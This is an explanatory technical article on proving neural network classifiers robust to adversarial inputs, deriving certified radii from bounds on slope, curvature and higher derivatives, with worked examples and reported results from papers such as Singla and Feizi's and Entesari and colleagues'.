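# Certifying neural networks against adversarial inputs with bounds on their derivatives

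## What a smoothness certificate promises

A smoothness certificate proves that a neural network classifier predicts the same class for every input within some distance of a given input. The proof uses a bound on the network's slope, on how quickly that slope changes, or on higher-order derivatives. Combining this bound with the network's scores at the given input gives the distance. No smaller change to the input can alter the predicted class, however the change is chosen.

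Interest in such proofs grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that trained networks classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would cause an error. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too faint for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does much less damage. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the networks still classified 51% of them correctly. Testing a network on noisy data therefore reveals little about its worst case.

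### Scores, margins and distances

A digit classifier computes a score for each of ten classes and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin, g, is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If an image scores 7.1 for "3" and 5.6 for "8", its margin against "8" is 1.5. Altering the image can change both scores, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie.

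A classifier with ten classes has nine margins, one between the class it predicts for an input and each of the other nine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the condition a certificate has to establish: if all the margins stay positive throughout a ball around the input, every point in the ball receives the same class.

The size of the ball depends on the norm, the rule for measuring how large a change is. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.01 is a change of size 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.84 in ℓ1, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing its norm. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier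 against Adversarial Manipulation*, note that the smallest adversarial change in ℓ∞ typically alters every pixel slightly, whereas the smallest in ℓ1 is sparse and may alter only one.

The true distance from an input x to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change δ that closes some margin:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : g(x + δ) ≤ 0 for some rival class }

A successful attack gives an upper bound on ε*, because the boundary cannot be farther away than the misclassified point. A certificate gives a lower bound, called the certified radius. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.9 and a certificate guarantees 0.3, then ε* is between 0.3 and 0.9.

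A certificate is sound if its radius never exceeds ε*. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a radius of zero is sound for every classifier. In practice, the danger is a vacuous bound, which is true but so large that the resulting radius is too small to be useful.

### Surviving attacks and having a proof

The standard defence without a proof is adversarial training, which searches for damaging changes to the training inputs and trains the network on the results. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that because this search is approximate, training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, so a stronger search could find errors later. This has happened repeatedly. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) recalls that Athalye and colleagues broke most of the empirical defences proposed at ICLR, a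 machine-learning conference, in 2018 by tailoring an attack to each. No attack can succeed within a certified radius, however strong it is. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that the guarantee also covers unintended changes, such as noise or a failing sensor.

Robustness and certifiability are separate properties, which Brau and colleagues call logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, and a fragile classifier can have an exact certificate. For example, a linear classifier with the margin g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 has a straight line as its boundary. The Euclidean distance from an input to that line is |g(x)|/5, where 5 is the length of the vector (3, 4). At the input (0.4, 0) the margin is 0.2, so the certified distance is exactly 0.04, and a change only slightly larger than that can alter the predicted class.

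A certificate does not guarantee that the network's answer is right. If the network confidently mistakes an 8 for a 3, the certificate proves that it will make the same mistake on every image within the certified radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius reaches a stated size. If a network classifies 970 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. If the best available attack of size 0.5 leaves 850 images correctly classified, the network's actual robust accuracy on that test set is between 60% and 85%, and only a better certificate or a better attack can narrow the range.

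### Slope, bend and higher derivatives

A feedforward network alternates linear maps with activations, which are simple nonlinear functions that act on each number separately. With D hidden layers, weight matrices W and offset vectors b, it computes

a₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), a₂ = σ(W₂a₁ + b₂), and so on up to a_D,

and then the scores W_{D+1}a_D + b_{D+1}. Common choices for the activation σ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

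An image has hundreds of inputs, but we can picture the derivatives of the margin g one direction at a time. If we move from x in a straight line along a direction u of length one, the margin after distance t is h(t) = g(x + tu). The first derivative of h is the slope of its graph, and the second describes how the graph bends. The k-th derivative of g along u is the k-th derivative of h.

The gradient ∇g lists the slopes of g along each input coordinate, and it determines the slope along any unit vector u, which is ∇g·u. The steepest slope in any direction equals the gradient's length. The Hessian H is the square table of second derivatives, and the bend along u is uᵀHu. The sharpest bend in any direction is the largest size of uᵀHu, which equals the spectral norm of H because H is symmetric. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean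 length. For example, a matrix that triples horizontal lengths and halves vertical ones turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches 3 from its center, so the matrix's spectral norm is 3.

The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. In one variable, the graph of g can never leave the wedge between two straight lines of slope L and −L through any of its points. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the link to derivatives: on a convex set, L equals the largest length of the gradient. The curvature constant K does the same job one level up:

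‖∇g(x) − ∇g(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖

A curvature bound K keeps the graph between two parabolas that touch it at x, one bending up and one bending down. Close to x, both parabolas stay near the tangent line, so a curvature bound can prove more than a slope bound when the curve is nearly flat at x. More generally, M_k bounds the k-th derivative, so M₁ bounds the slope and M₂ bounds the curvature. ReLU has no finite K because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so curvature certificates in their basic form need smooth activations.

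These constants also depend on the region where they have to hold. The global Lipschitz constant of tanh is 1, its slope at zero. At x = 2 the slope is only 0.07, and within half a unit of that point it stays below 0.19, which is a local bound. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an intermediate notion, the anchored constant, which fixes one of the two points being compared at the input under certification and lets the other be any point. For tanh at x = 2, the anchored constant is below 0.582.

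Local and global constants differ greatly for classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over wide regions and changes abruptly between them. The abrupt changes alone determine its global constant, even when the input being certified is far from them. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds from global constants.

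### Why nobody just computes the distance

The obvious alternative is to calculate ε* itself. For ReLU networks, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies one set of linear constraints while the network's output satisfies another. For instance, the input might have to be an image within 0.1 of x in every pixel, and the output might have to score "8" at least as high as "3". Checking a proposed input is easy, because it only requires running the network once, but finding one is hard. Complete verification, which always ends in a proof or a counterexample, has to settle whether such an input exists.

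Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three true-or-false statements hold. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can check a clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value y for a clause equals 1 if any of its three statements is true and 0 if none is. An input that makes the y values of all n clauses add up to n is therefore a solution of the formula. A further gadget forces the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula, but 3-SAT is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

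Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. In the worst case, a naive search through n units must therefore check 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because their algorithm could skip most of the on/off splits. But image classifiers are far bigger, and Brau and colleagues judge complete verification out of reach for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

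Smooth activations have no on and off states to enumerate, and Entesari and colleagues consider the exact distance effectively intractable for them as well. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, note that smooth networks lack a general complete formulation like the one for ReLU networks, although a verifier can approach completeness by splitting the input region into ever smaller pieces and bounding each.

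A lower bound is sometimes exact, and a check can confirm it. Singla and Feizi used curvature bounds to turn the problem of finding the distance to the decision boundary into a convex one. Whenever the solution landed on the boundary, it was provably the closest boundary point to the input. On MNIST, this happened for 44% of inputs on a two-layer network trained with a curvature penalty, and for 20% on a four-layer one. Without the penalty, the shares were 2% and 0.01%.

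### Two reasons for a tiny radius

A certificate may return a tiny radius because the network bends sharply near the input, which calls for training it differently, or because the bound overstates how much the network bends, which calls for a tighter bound.

A bound on the Lipschitz constant can be too high even for a network with one input. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The fastest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the spectral norms of its layers. Here the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches lengths by √2, and the second adds the two entries, which can stretch lengths by √2 again. The product is 2, twice the true constant, because multiplying each layer's worst case ignores the fact that the two ReLUs are never active together. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as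 a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that this method cannot give a bound below 2 for this function, and that the overestimate is worse for functions with more bends.

The error grows with depth. If each of ten layers can at most double lengths, the product of their bounds is 1,024, even if no input meets the worst case in every layer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that global bounds grow exponentially with depth, while the gradients near a particular input may be much smaller. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, Szegedy and colleagues listed eight layer bounds between 2.75 and 11, whose product is about 793,000. With a constant of that size, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of roughly 0.00001. They warned that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

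Separating the two causes requires a second measurement on the same network. Singla and Feizi provide one for sigmoid networks on MNIST (the sigmoid is an S-shaped activation much like tanh). On a four-layer network with ordinary training, their curvature certificate averaged 0.0045, while CROWN, an older certificate built on bounds on slopes, averaged 0.195. Both certificates are sound, so the average distance to the boundary is at least 43 times what the curvature certificate could prove, and that certificate was small mostly because its bound was loose. On a two-layer network, the curvature certificate was the larger of the two, at 0.485 compared with 0.284 for CROWN.

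They also compared their upper bound on curvature with a lower bound, which they got by evaluating the Hessian at real test images. The gap between the bounds widened with depth and shrank markedly when training penalised curvature. If the bounds are close, a loose curvature bound can't be the reason for a small certified radius. An attack that succeeds with a tiny change also helps explain a small radius, because it proves that the decision boundary is near. A failed attack may only mean that the search was weak.

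### From layer norms to derivatives of every order

Much of the field's history is an effort to reduce that overstatement. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied layer norms in 2013. In 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko gave what they describe as the first formal guarantees for individual inputs, using the largest gradient within a ball around the input. Second-order certificates followed in 2020, when Singla and Feizi bounded the Hessian of deep networks. In 2024 Entesari and colleagues extended curvature bounds to more general layered networks and gave the radius in closed form. Entesari and Fazlyab went one order higher in May 2026 with a computable bound on how fast the Hessian can change. Meanwhile, bounds on derivatives of all orders came from numerical integration, where they control the error of the computed integral. Keller, Kuo, Nuyens and Sloan derived such bounds for smooth deep networks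 whose weights obey fixed limits. Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026), in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube*, built on their argument and found that applying it directly gives bounds that generally grow exponentially with depth. For sufficiently wide tanh networks with random weights, they proved that, with high probability, the bound on first derivatives does not depend on depth and the bound on a mixed derivative in k different inputs grows only as D^(k−1), where D is the depth. Their theorem covers networks at random initialisation, before training.

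## Turning derivative bounds into a certified radius

We turn a derivative bound into a certificate by combining it with the margin at the input. In the simplest case, we divide the margin by the bound. If the margin is 2 and can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, it stays positive for every change smaller than 2/5 = 0.4.

### Dividing the margin by the slope

The Lipschitz condition implies that g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below the Lipschitz radius:

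r = g/L

Each rival class has its own margin and its own constant L, and the certified radius is the smallest ratio of margin to constant. Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds the score for "8" by 1.5, with L = 3, and the score for "5" by 2, with L = 8. The two radii are 0.5 and 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25 and is set by "5", even though "8" is the runner-up. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes how to check a chosen perturbation size ε by computing one constant per rival and confirming that every margin exceeds ε times its constant.

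The constants should bound the derivatives of the margin, not those of the separate scores. Suppose a network with one input x gives one class the score 10x + 1 and its rival 9x. Adding the two slopes gives a bound of 19, but the margin is x + 1, whose slope is 1. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) make the same point about curvature in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, where individual scores may bend sharply near an input as long as they bend in the same way.

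A linear margin has the same slope everywhere, so the Lipschitz radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives the formula for this radius in two norms. A change of size r can lower a linear function by at most r times the dual norm of its gradient. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are dual to each other. The earlier example g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 has gradient (3, 4), whose norm is 5 in ℓ2, 7 in ℓ1 and 4 in ℓ∞. With a margin of 0.2, the radius is therefore 0.2/5 = 0.04 for Euclidean changes, 0.2/7 ≈ 0.029 for ℓ∞ changes and 0.2/4 = 0.05 for ℓ1 changes.

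The certified radius is easy to improve when the margin is curved. One of the two points in the derivation is always x, so the anchored constant of Entesari and colleagues can replace the global one. For example, a one-input classifier with margin tanh(x) has its boundary at 0. At x = 2, the margin is 0.964 and the true distance to the boundary is 2. The global constant of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.96, and the anchored constant of 0.582 gives 1.66. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the straight line L‖δ‖ with a concave curve, which can level off for activations such as tanh. The Lipschitz bound is a special case of this method.

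### Starting from the actual gradient

To compute the Lipschitz radius, we assume that the margin falls at its steepest possible rate starting at x. We can improve on this assumption by computing the margin's gradient at x, which takes one backward pass through the network. Let b be the length of that gradient, and let h(t) again be the margin at distance t from x along a direction u.

At the start, the slope h′(0) is at least −b. The curvature constant K limits how quickly the slope can change, so after a distance t it is at least −b − Kt. Adding up the slope from 0 to r gives

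h(r) ≥ g − br − ½Kr²

This is Taylor's theorem with the worst case in place of the remainder. The right-hand side reaches zero at the positive root of ½Kr² + br − g = 0, which is the second-order radius:

r = (−b + √(b² + 2Kg)) / K

With g = 2, b = 1 and K = 4, the radius is (−1 + √17)/4 ≈ 0.78. No larger radius follows from these three numbers alone, because a margin that falls along the parabola 2 − t − 2t² has this starting value, slope and curvature and reaches zero at 0.78.

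Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, gave an early version of this closed form. Their K is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian within a ball around x, so they also cap the radius at the edge of the ball. Mustafa and colleagues reached the same bound in another form. When K is the same everywhere, it reduces to

r = g / (b + ½Kr)

Here the curvature radius has the same form as a Lipschitz radius, but with a smaller slope in the denominator. The bound allows a slope of at most b at the input and b + Kr at distance r from it, and the denominator is their average, b + ½Kr. In the example, the average is 2.56, and 2/2.56 is again 0.78.

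Multiplying the top and bottom of the closed form by b + √(b² + 2Kg) gives 2g/(b + √(b² + 2Kg)), which shows both of its limits. As K shrinks to zero, the radius approaches g/b, the exact distance for a linear margin. As K grows, the gradient matters less and less, and the radius approaches √(2g/K). For g = 2 and b = 1:

| K | Second-order radius | √(2g/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none |
| 1 | 1.24 | 2 |
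| 4 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The last column is always too large because it omits b. If K = 4, it gives a radius of 1, although the parabola above crosses zero at 0.78. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) found this kind of error in a published certificate, which was meant to state how far a network's internal features can move before the loss rises by more than 0.0001. Its formula gave a radius of 0.0299, but a change of size 0.01 raised the loss by 0.00232, 23 times the tolerance. The formula had left out the first-order term, which is safe only where the gradient is exactly zero.

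Anchoring also helps here, because the derivation compares gradients at other points only with the gradient at x. In the tanh example, where b is 0.071, the global curvature constant of 0.77 certifies a radius of 1.49. The anchored constant is about 0.50 and certifies a radius of 1.83, compared with a true distance of 2.

### When curvature beats slope

Neither radius is always larger. To find the break-even point, we ask whether the second-order bound is still non-negative at the Lipschitz radius. Substituting r = g/L into g − br − ½Kr² ≥ 0 and solving for K gives

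K ≤ 2L(L − b)/g

Entesari and colleagues prove this condition for a single rival class. With g = 2, L = 5 and b = 1, the threshold is 2 × 5 × 4/2 = 20. At K = 20, both certificates give a radius of 0.4. The curvature certificate's radius is almost twice the Lipschitz one at K = 4 and less than half of it at K = 100.

The factor L − b measures how much the Lipschitz bound exaggerates the slope at x. If b equals L, the margin already falls as steeply as L allows, and no positive K can improve on g/L. A global L usually comes from a steep region far from x, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. With L and b fixed, the threshold is inversely proportional to the margin, so it rises to 200 for a margin of 0.2 and drops to 2 for a margin of 20. When the boundary is near, curvature has little distance over which to change the slope, so even a poor bound on it reduces the certified radius only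 slightly.

Weng and colleagues compared the two kinds of radius on a seven-layer convolutional network with tanh activations, which classified 72.6% of its validation images of small colour photographs (the CIFAR dataset) correctly. They estimated the largest gradient and the largest Hessian near each image by sampling points and fitting an extreme-value distribution to the results. Sampling can miss the true maximum, so the resulting scores are estimates and not certificates. They chose three kinds of rival class and ran a strong attack for comparison:

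| Rival class | Mean score from slope | Mean score from curvature | Images where curvature scored higher | Mean size of successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |

Curvature did best against the runner-up, which has the smallest margin, as the break-even condition would suggest. But the size of the margin can't be the whole explanation, because curvature did better against the least likely class, which has the largest margin, than against a random class. Both scores were also about four to seven times smaller than the attack sizes.

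Because both certificates are sound, we can always keep the larger one. If L and K are global, we can also use them together. The slope starts at b or less, steepens by at most K per unit of distance, and can never exceed L. In the worst case it reaches L after a distance of (L − b)/K. If the margin is still positive there, it falls in a straight line afterwards, and the combined radius is

r = g/L + (L − b)²/(2KL)

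Where the two certificates tie at 0.40, combining them gives 0.48. At K = 100 the combination gives 0.416, so the curvature bound adds a little to the Lipschitz radius even when the radius it gives on its own is much smaller. If the margin is used up before the slope reaches L, as it is at K = 4, the second-order radius applies unchanged.

The names for these certificates vary between papers. Weng and colleagues name them after the derivative being bounded, so they call the Lipschitz score first-order and the curvature score second-order. Entesari and colleagues name them after the derivative evaluated at x, so they call the same two certificates zeroth-order and first-order. Entesari and Fazlyab extend this naming to a second-order certificate, which evaluates the Hessian at x and bounds how fast it changes.

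### Searching for the nearest boundary point

The closed form uses only three numbers and discards everything else about the network. Singla and Feizi kept the network in the calculation. Their Curvature-based Robustness Certificate, or CRC, starts from the exact problem of minimising ½‖x′ − x‖² over all points x′ on the boundary g(x′) = 0. Because solving it directly is intractable, they removed the constraint and attached a price η, called a multiplier, to the margin:

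d(η) = min over all x′ of [½‖x′ − x‖² + ηg(x′)]

At the nearest boundary point the margin is zero, so the expression in brackets equals half the squared distance, ½ε*². The minimum over all points cannot be higher, so every value of η gives a lower bound on the distance if we can find that minimum.

Curvature makes that possible. The Hessian of the expression in brackets is I + ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the margin. Suppose that the eigenvalues of H always lie between a negative number m and a positive number M. Then I + ηH has no negative eigenvalues as long as

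−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m

Within this range the inner problem is convex, so simple descent finds the global minimum. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi set M = K and m = −K, using the layer-by-layer curvature bound derived in a later section, so the range becomes −1/K ≤ η ≤ 1/K.

The inner iteration minimises the expression for a fixed η. At the current point x_k, it replaces ηg with a parabola that touches it there and lies above it everywhere else. The lowest point of the simplified expression is the next iterate:

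x_{k+1} = (x + |ηK|x_k − η∇g(x_k)) / (1 + |ηK|)

This is a weighted average of the original image and the current point, plus a step that lowers the margin when η is positive. Singla and Feizi run at most 20 iterations.

An outer loop searches for the best η by bisection. At η = 0 the solution is the original image, where the margin is positive. A larger η puts more weight on lowering the margin, which moves the solution towards the boundary. If the margin at the solution is positive, the algorithm continues in the upper half of the remaining range, and otherwise in the lower half. After at most 30 steps, it returns the final point, x_cert. The search can take 600 gradient evaluations for each rival class, whereas the closed form needs one.

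In return, the search can prove that its answer is exact. If the margin at x_cert is zero, then x_cert is a boundary point, so the nearest boundary point cannot be farther away. But the lower bound d(η) is now exactly half the squared distance to x_cert, so the nearest boundary point cannot be closer either. Singla and Feizi's full MNIST results, for sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer, add the three-layer case and the accuracies to the shares given earlier. They count the output layer, so their two-layer network has one hidden layer. The penalty weight γ sets how strongly training discourages a large curvature bound:

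| Layers | γ | Accuracy | Exact certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 19.53% |

The penalty has such a large effect because it directly lowers K, which limits how far the search can move from x. The gradient of the expression in brackets vanishes at the solution, so x_cert − x = −η∇g(x_cert), and the distance travelled is η times the slope at x_cert. Since η cannot exceed 1/K, the search reaches the nearest boundary point only if K is at most the slope there divided by the point's distance from x. For example, if the slope is 1 and the distance is 2, K must be 0.5 or less. An ordinary network with a loose curvature bound almost never meets this condition. Lowering K with the penalty reduces accuracy by half a percentage point for two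 layers and three points for four.

When the condition fails, the search stops at η = 1/K with some margin left over. Singla and Feizi then report the distance from x to x_cert as the certificate. That distance is sound but smaller than necessary, because the leftover margin also counts towards the lower bound. The full bound is √(2d), or

√(‖x_cert − x‖² + 2ηg(x_cert))

For example, take the linear margin 2 − t, where the true distance is 2, with a loose curvature bound of K = 4. At the largest allowed multiplier, η = 0.25, the solution is at t = 0.25, where the remaining margin is 1.75. The reported distance would be 0.25, compared with 0.97 for the full bound and 0.78 for the closed form. With the same K, the full bound is never below the closed form, because the network's margin lies on or above the parabola used to derive the closed form. The reported distance can be lower than the closed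 form, as it is here. Some of the very small averages for networks without the penalty, such as the 0.0045 on four layers, may therefore result from reporting this distance instead of the full bound, as well as from the looseness of K.

Singla and Feizi also use the same method to find the lowest margin within a ball of fixed radius. If the solution lies on the surface of the ball, it is provably the worst change of that size. In that case, if the lowest margin is positive, no attack of that size can succeed, and if it is negative, the solution is itself a successful attack. At a radius of 0.5, the solution lay on the surface for every input on all three networks trained with the penalty. Without the penalty, it did so for 5.05% of inputs on the two-layer network and for none on the three- and four-layer networks. In most of their experiments, they computed the margin against only the runner-up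 class, and a full guarantee requires the same calculation for the other eight classes.

### Bending in only one direction

The margin of the original image is positive, so only positive values of η matter in the search for a certificate. The upper limit −1/m and the closed form both depend on how sharply the margin can bend downwards, not upwards. An upward bend slows the fall of the margin, so K need only bound the downward bend.

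A convex function never bends downwards. Its graph lies on or above every tangent, so g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − b‖δ‖, and the certified radius is

r = g/b

The formula requires no curvature constant, and the only slope it uses is the one at x. For example, the margin g(t) = t² − 1 is positive outside the interval from −1 to 1. At t = 3 the margin is 8 and the slope is 6, so the radius is 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The second-order formula with K = 2 gives only 1.12, because it allows for the margin curving downward when it actually curves upward. The true distance to the decision boundary is 2.

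The shortcut of dividing the margin by the magnitude of its slope works for only one class. For inputs inside the interval, the margin is 1 − t², which curves downwards. At t = 0.5 the margin is 0.75 and its slope is −1, so the shortcut gives a radius of 0.75. This is too large, because the boundary is only 0.5 away. The second-order formula gives exactly 0.5.

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built a classifier for problems where only one class needs certified protection. For example, malware writers want their files classified as harmless, but nobody gains from having harmless files flagged as malware. The network computes a convex margin that is positive for the sensitive class, which is malware in this example. To keep the margin convex, the network uses ReLU activations and non-negative weights in every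 layer after the first. This works because sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function preserves convexity. Direct connections from the input to later layers may have weights of either sign. The kinks that ReLU introduces don't prevent certification, because a convex function has a supporting plane even at a kink.

A convex margin on its own can only separate classes when the inputs of the other class fit inside a convex region. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore place a simple fixed map φ in front of the network. On colour images, φ subtracts the average colour μ and passes on both x − μ and its absolute value |x − μ|. The map can stretch Euclidean distances by up to √2, so they divide the radius by the same factor:

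r = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · b)

where Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ and b is now the slope with respect to the features φ(x).

The certificate takes one forward and one backward pass. On images of cats and dogs it took 0.0018 seconds per input, compared with 5.8 seconds for a method that classifies many noisy copies of the image and 9.1 seconds for a leading verifier to check a single property. The restriction on the weights lowers accuracy on hard tasks. The network classified 68.0% of the cats and dogs correctly, compared with 76.1% for a competitor with norm-preserving layers. On the easier task of telling a 3 from an 8, it was 99.0% accurate. Its certified radii matched or exceeded those of the other methods in the ℓ1 norm, and were comparable but not the best in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. When malware is encoded as an image with one pixel per byte, an ℓ1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to as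 many as r bytes.

A certificate can also depend on which way the function curves. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) gives a classifier, ELLIPS, a certified radius that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing local curvature. The radius takes a second-order form if that eigenvalue is negative, and otherwise its formula resembles a first-order one.

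### Proving that an attack exists

A curvature bound also limits how much an upward bend can help the classifier. If we walk straight down the gradient from x, the margin after a distance t is at most

g − bt + ½Kt²

If this parabola reaches zero, so has the margin, and the predicted class must have lost its lead by then. Entesari and colleagues call the result an attack certificate. Its radius is the smaller root:

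r̄ = (b − √(b² − 2Kg)) / K

The root exists only if b² ≥ 2Kg. Otherwise the parabola turns upwards before it reaches zero, and the bound gives no attack certificate. For g = 2 and b = 1, K has to be at most 0.25, which is 1/80 of the break-even value of 20 in the earlier example. With K = 0.2, the attack certificate is 2.76 and the ordinary certificate is 1.71, so the distance to the boundary is between those two values. As K approaches zero, both certificates approach g/b = 2.

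Entesari and colleagues tested attack certificates on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a six-layer network with a penalty on its curvature bound, and it classified 56.19% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The allowed change was 36/255, or about 0.14, in the Euclidean norm. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, each number changes by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

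The network's certified accuracy at this size was 47.16%. Attack certificates existed for 808 images, 645 of which required a change no larger than 36/255. Subtracting those 645 images caps the robust accuracy at 56.19 − 6.45 = 49.74%, so Entesari and colleagues concluded that it lies between 47.16% and 49.74%.

They had already measured a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and moves back into the allowed ball whenever it steps outside. The network still classified 48.46% of the images correctly under this attack. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 47.16% and 48.46%, a gap half as wide as the one from the attack certificates. PGD fooled the network on 773 of the images that it had classified correctly, and at least 128 of those had no attack certificate at this perturbation size. Where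 an attack certificate exists, it is faster than PGD because it replaces the search with a single gradient and a curvature bound.

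## Choosing activations and the set of inputs

A certificate needs finite derivative bounds. Whether a network has them depends on its activations, its other layers and the set of inputs where the bounds must hold.

### What each order requires

A Lipschitz certificate requires activations with a bounded slope, which ReLU and all the common smooth activations have. A curvature certificate also requires the slope to be Lipschitz, which rules out jumps. The chain rule shows why both conditions matter. If a unit outputs a = σ(z), and z varies as we move along a line through the input space, then

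a″ = σ″(z)(z′)² + σ′(z)z″

The first term contains the activation's second derivative. The second term multiplies the activation's slope by the curvature from earlier layers. The squared ReLU, for example, has a second derivative that never exceeds 2, but its slope is unbounded. Two such units in a row compute x⁴ for positive x, and its second derivative, 12x², grows without bound.

In the same way, a bound of order k requires bounds on all the activation's derivatives from the first to the k-th. The k-th derivative may not exist at isolated points, as long as the derivative below it is Lipschitz. For k = 2, an example is ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones. Its slope rises smoothly to 1 and then stays there. The second derivative does not exist at zero, where it drops from 1 to 0, but the slope never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. The certificate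 of Entesari and colleagues assumes only a Lipschitz slope, so it covers ELU.

Bounds for all orders at once need a limit on how fast the activation's derivatives grow. Dick and colleagues use the condition

|σ^(r)(x)| ≤ r!·C^(r−1) for every order r and every x

which feeds a recursion through the layers that a later section describes. For tanh, C = 2/π ≈ 0.64 is enough. The fifth derivative of tanh, for instance, reaches 16 at zero, and the condition allows 19.7. Being infinitely differentiable is not sufficient. The condition forces the activation to equal its Taylor series near every point, so no activation that is exactly zero on an interval can satisfy it, apart from zero itself. This excludes a smoothed ReLU that differs from the original only near the kink.

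### The largest first and second derivatives

Singla and Feizi derive the limits for the sigmoid, tanh and softplus, which is ln(1 + eˣ). The same method, setting the next derivative to zero, gives the limits for GELU and SiLU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU multiplies x by the sigmoid of x.

| Activation | Largest slope | Lowest second derivative | Highest second derivative |
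|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 | 0.096 |
| tanh | 1 | −0.770 | 0.770 |
| Softplus | 1 (never quite reached) | 0 | 0.25 |
| GELU | 1.129 | −0.108 | 0.798 |
| SiLU | 1.100 | −0.037 | 0.5 |
| ELU | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second derivative of GELU is (2 − x²)φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. It is largest at x = 0, where it equals 2φ(0) ≈ 0.798, and it is zero at x = √2, where GELU's slope peaks. The slope of SiLU peaks near x = 2.40.

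Most activations are 1-Lipschitz, so it is easy to overlook that the slopes of GELU and SiLU can exceed 1. GELU's maximum slope is about 1.129, and leaving out this factor in a network with 12 GELU layers could understate the Lipschitz bound by a factor of 4.3 and make the certificate unsound.

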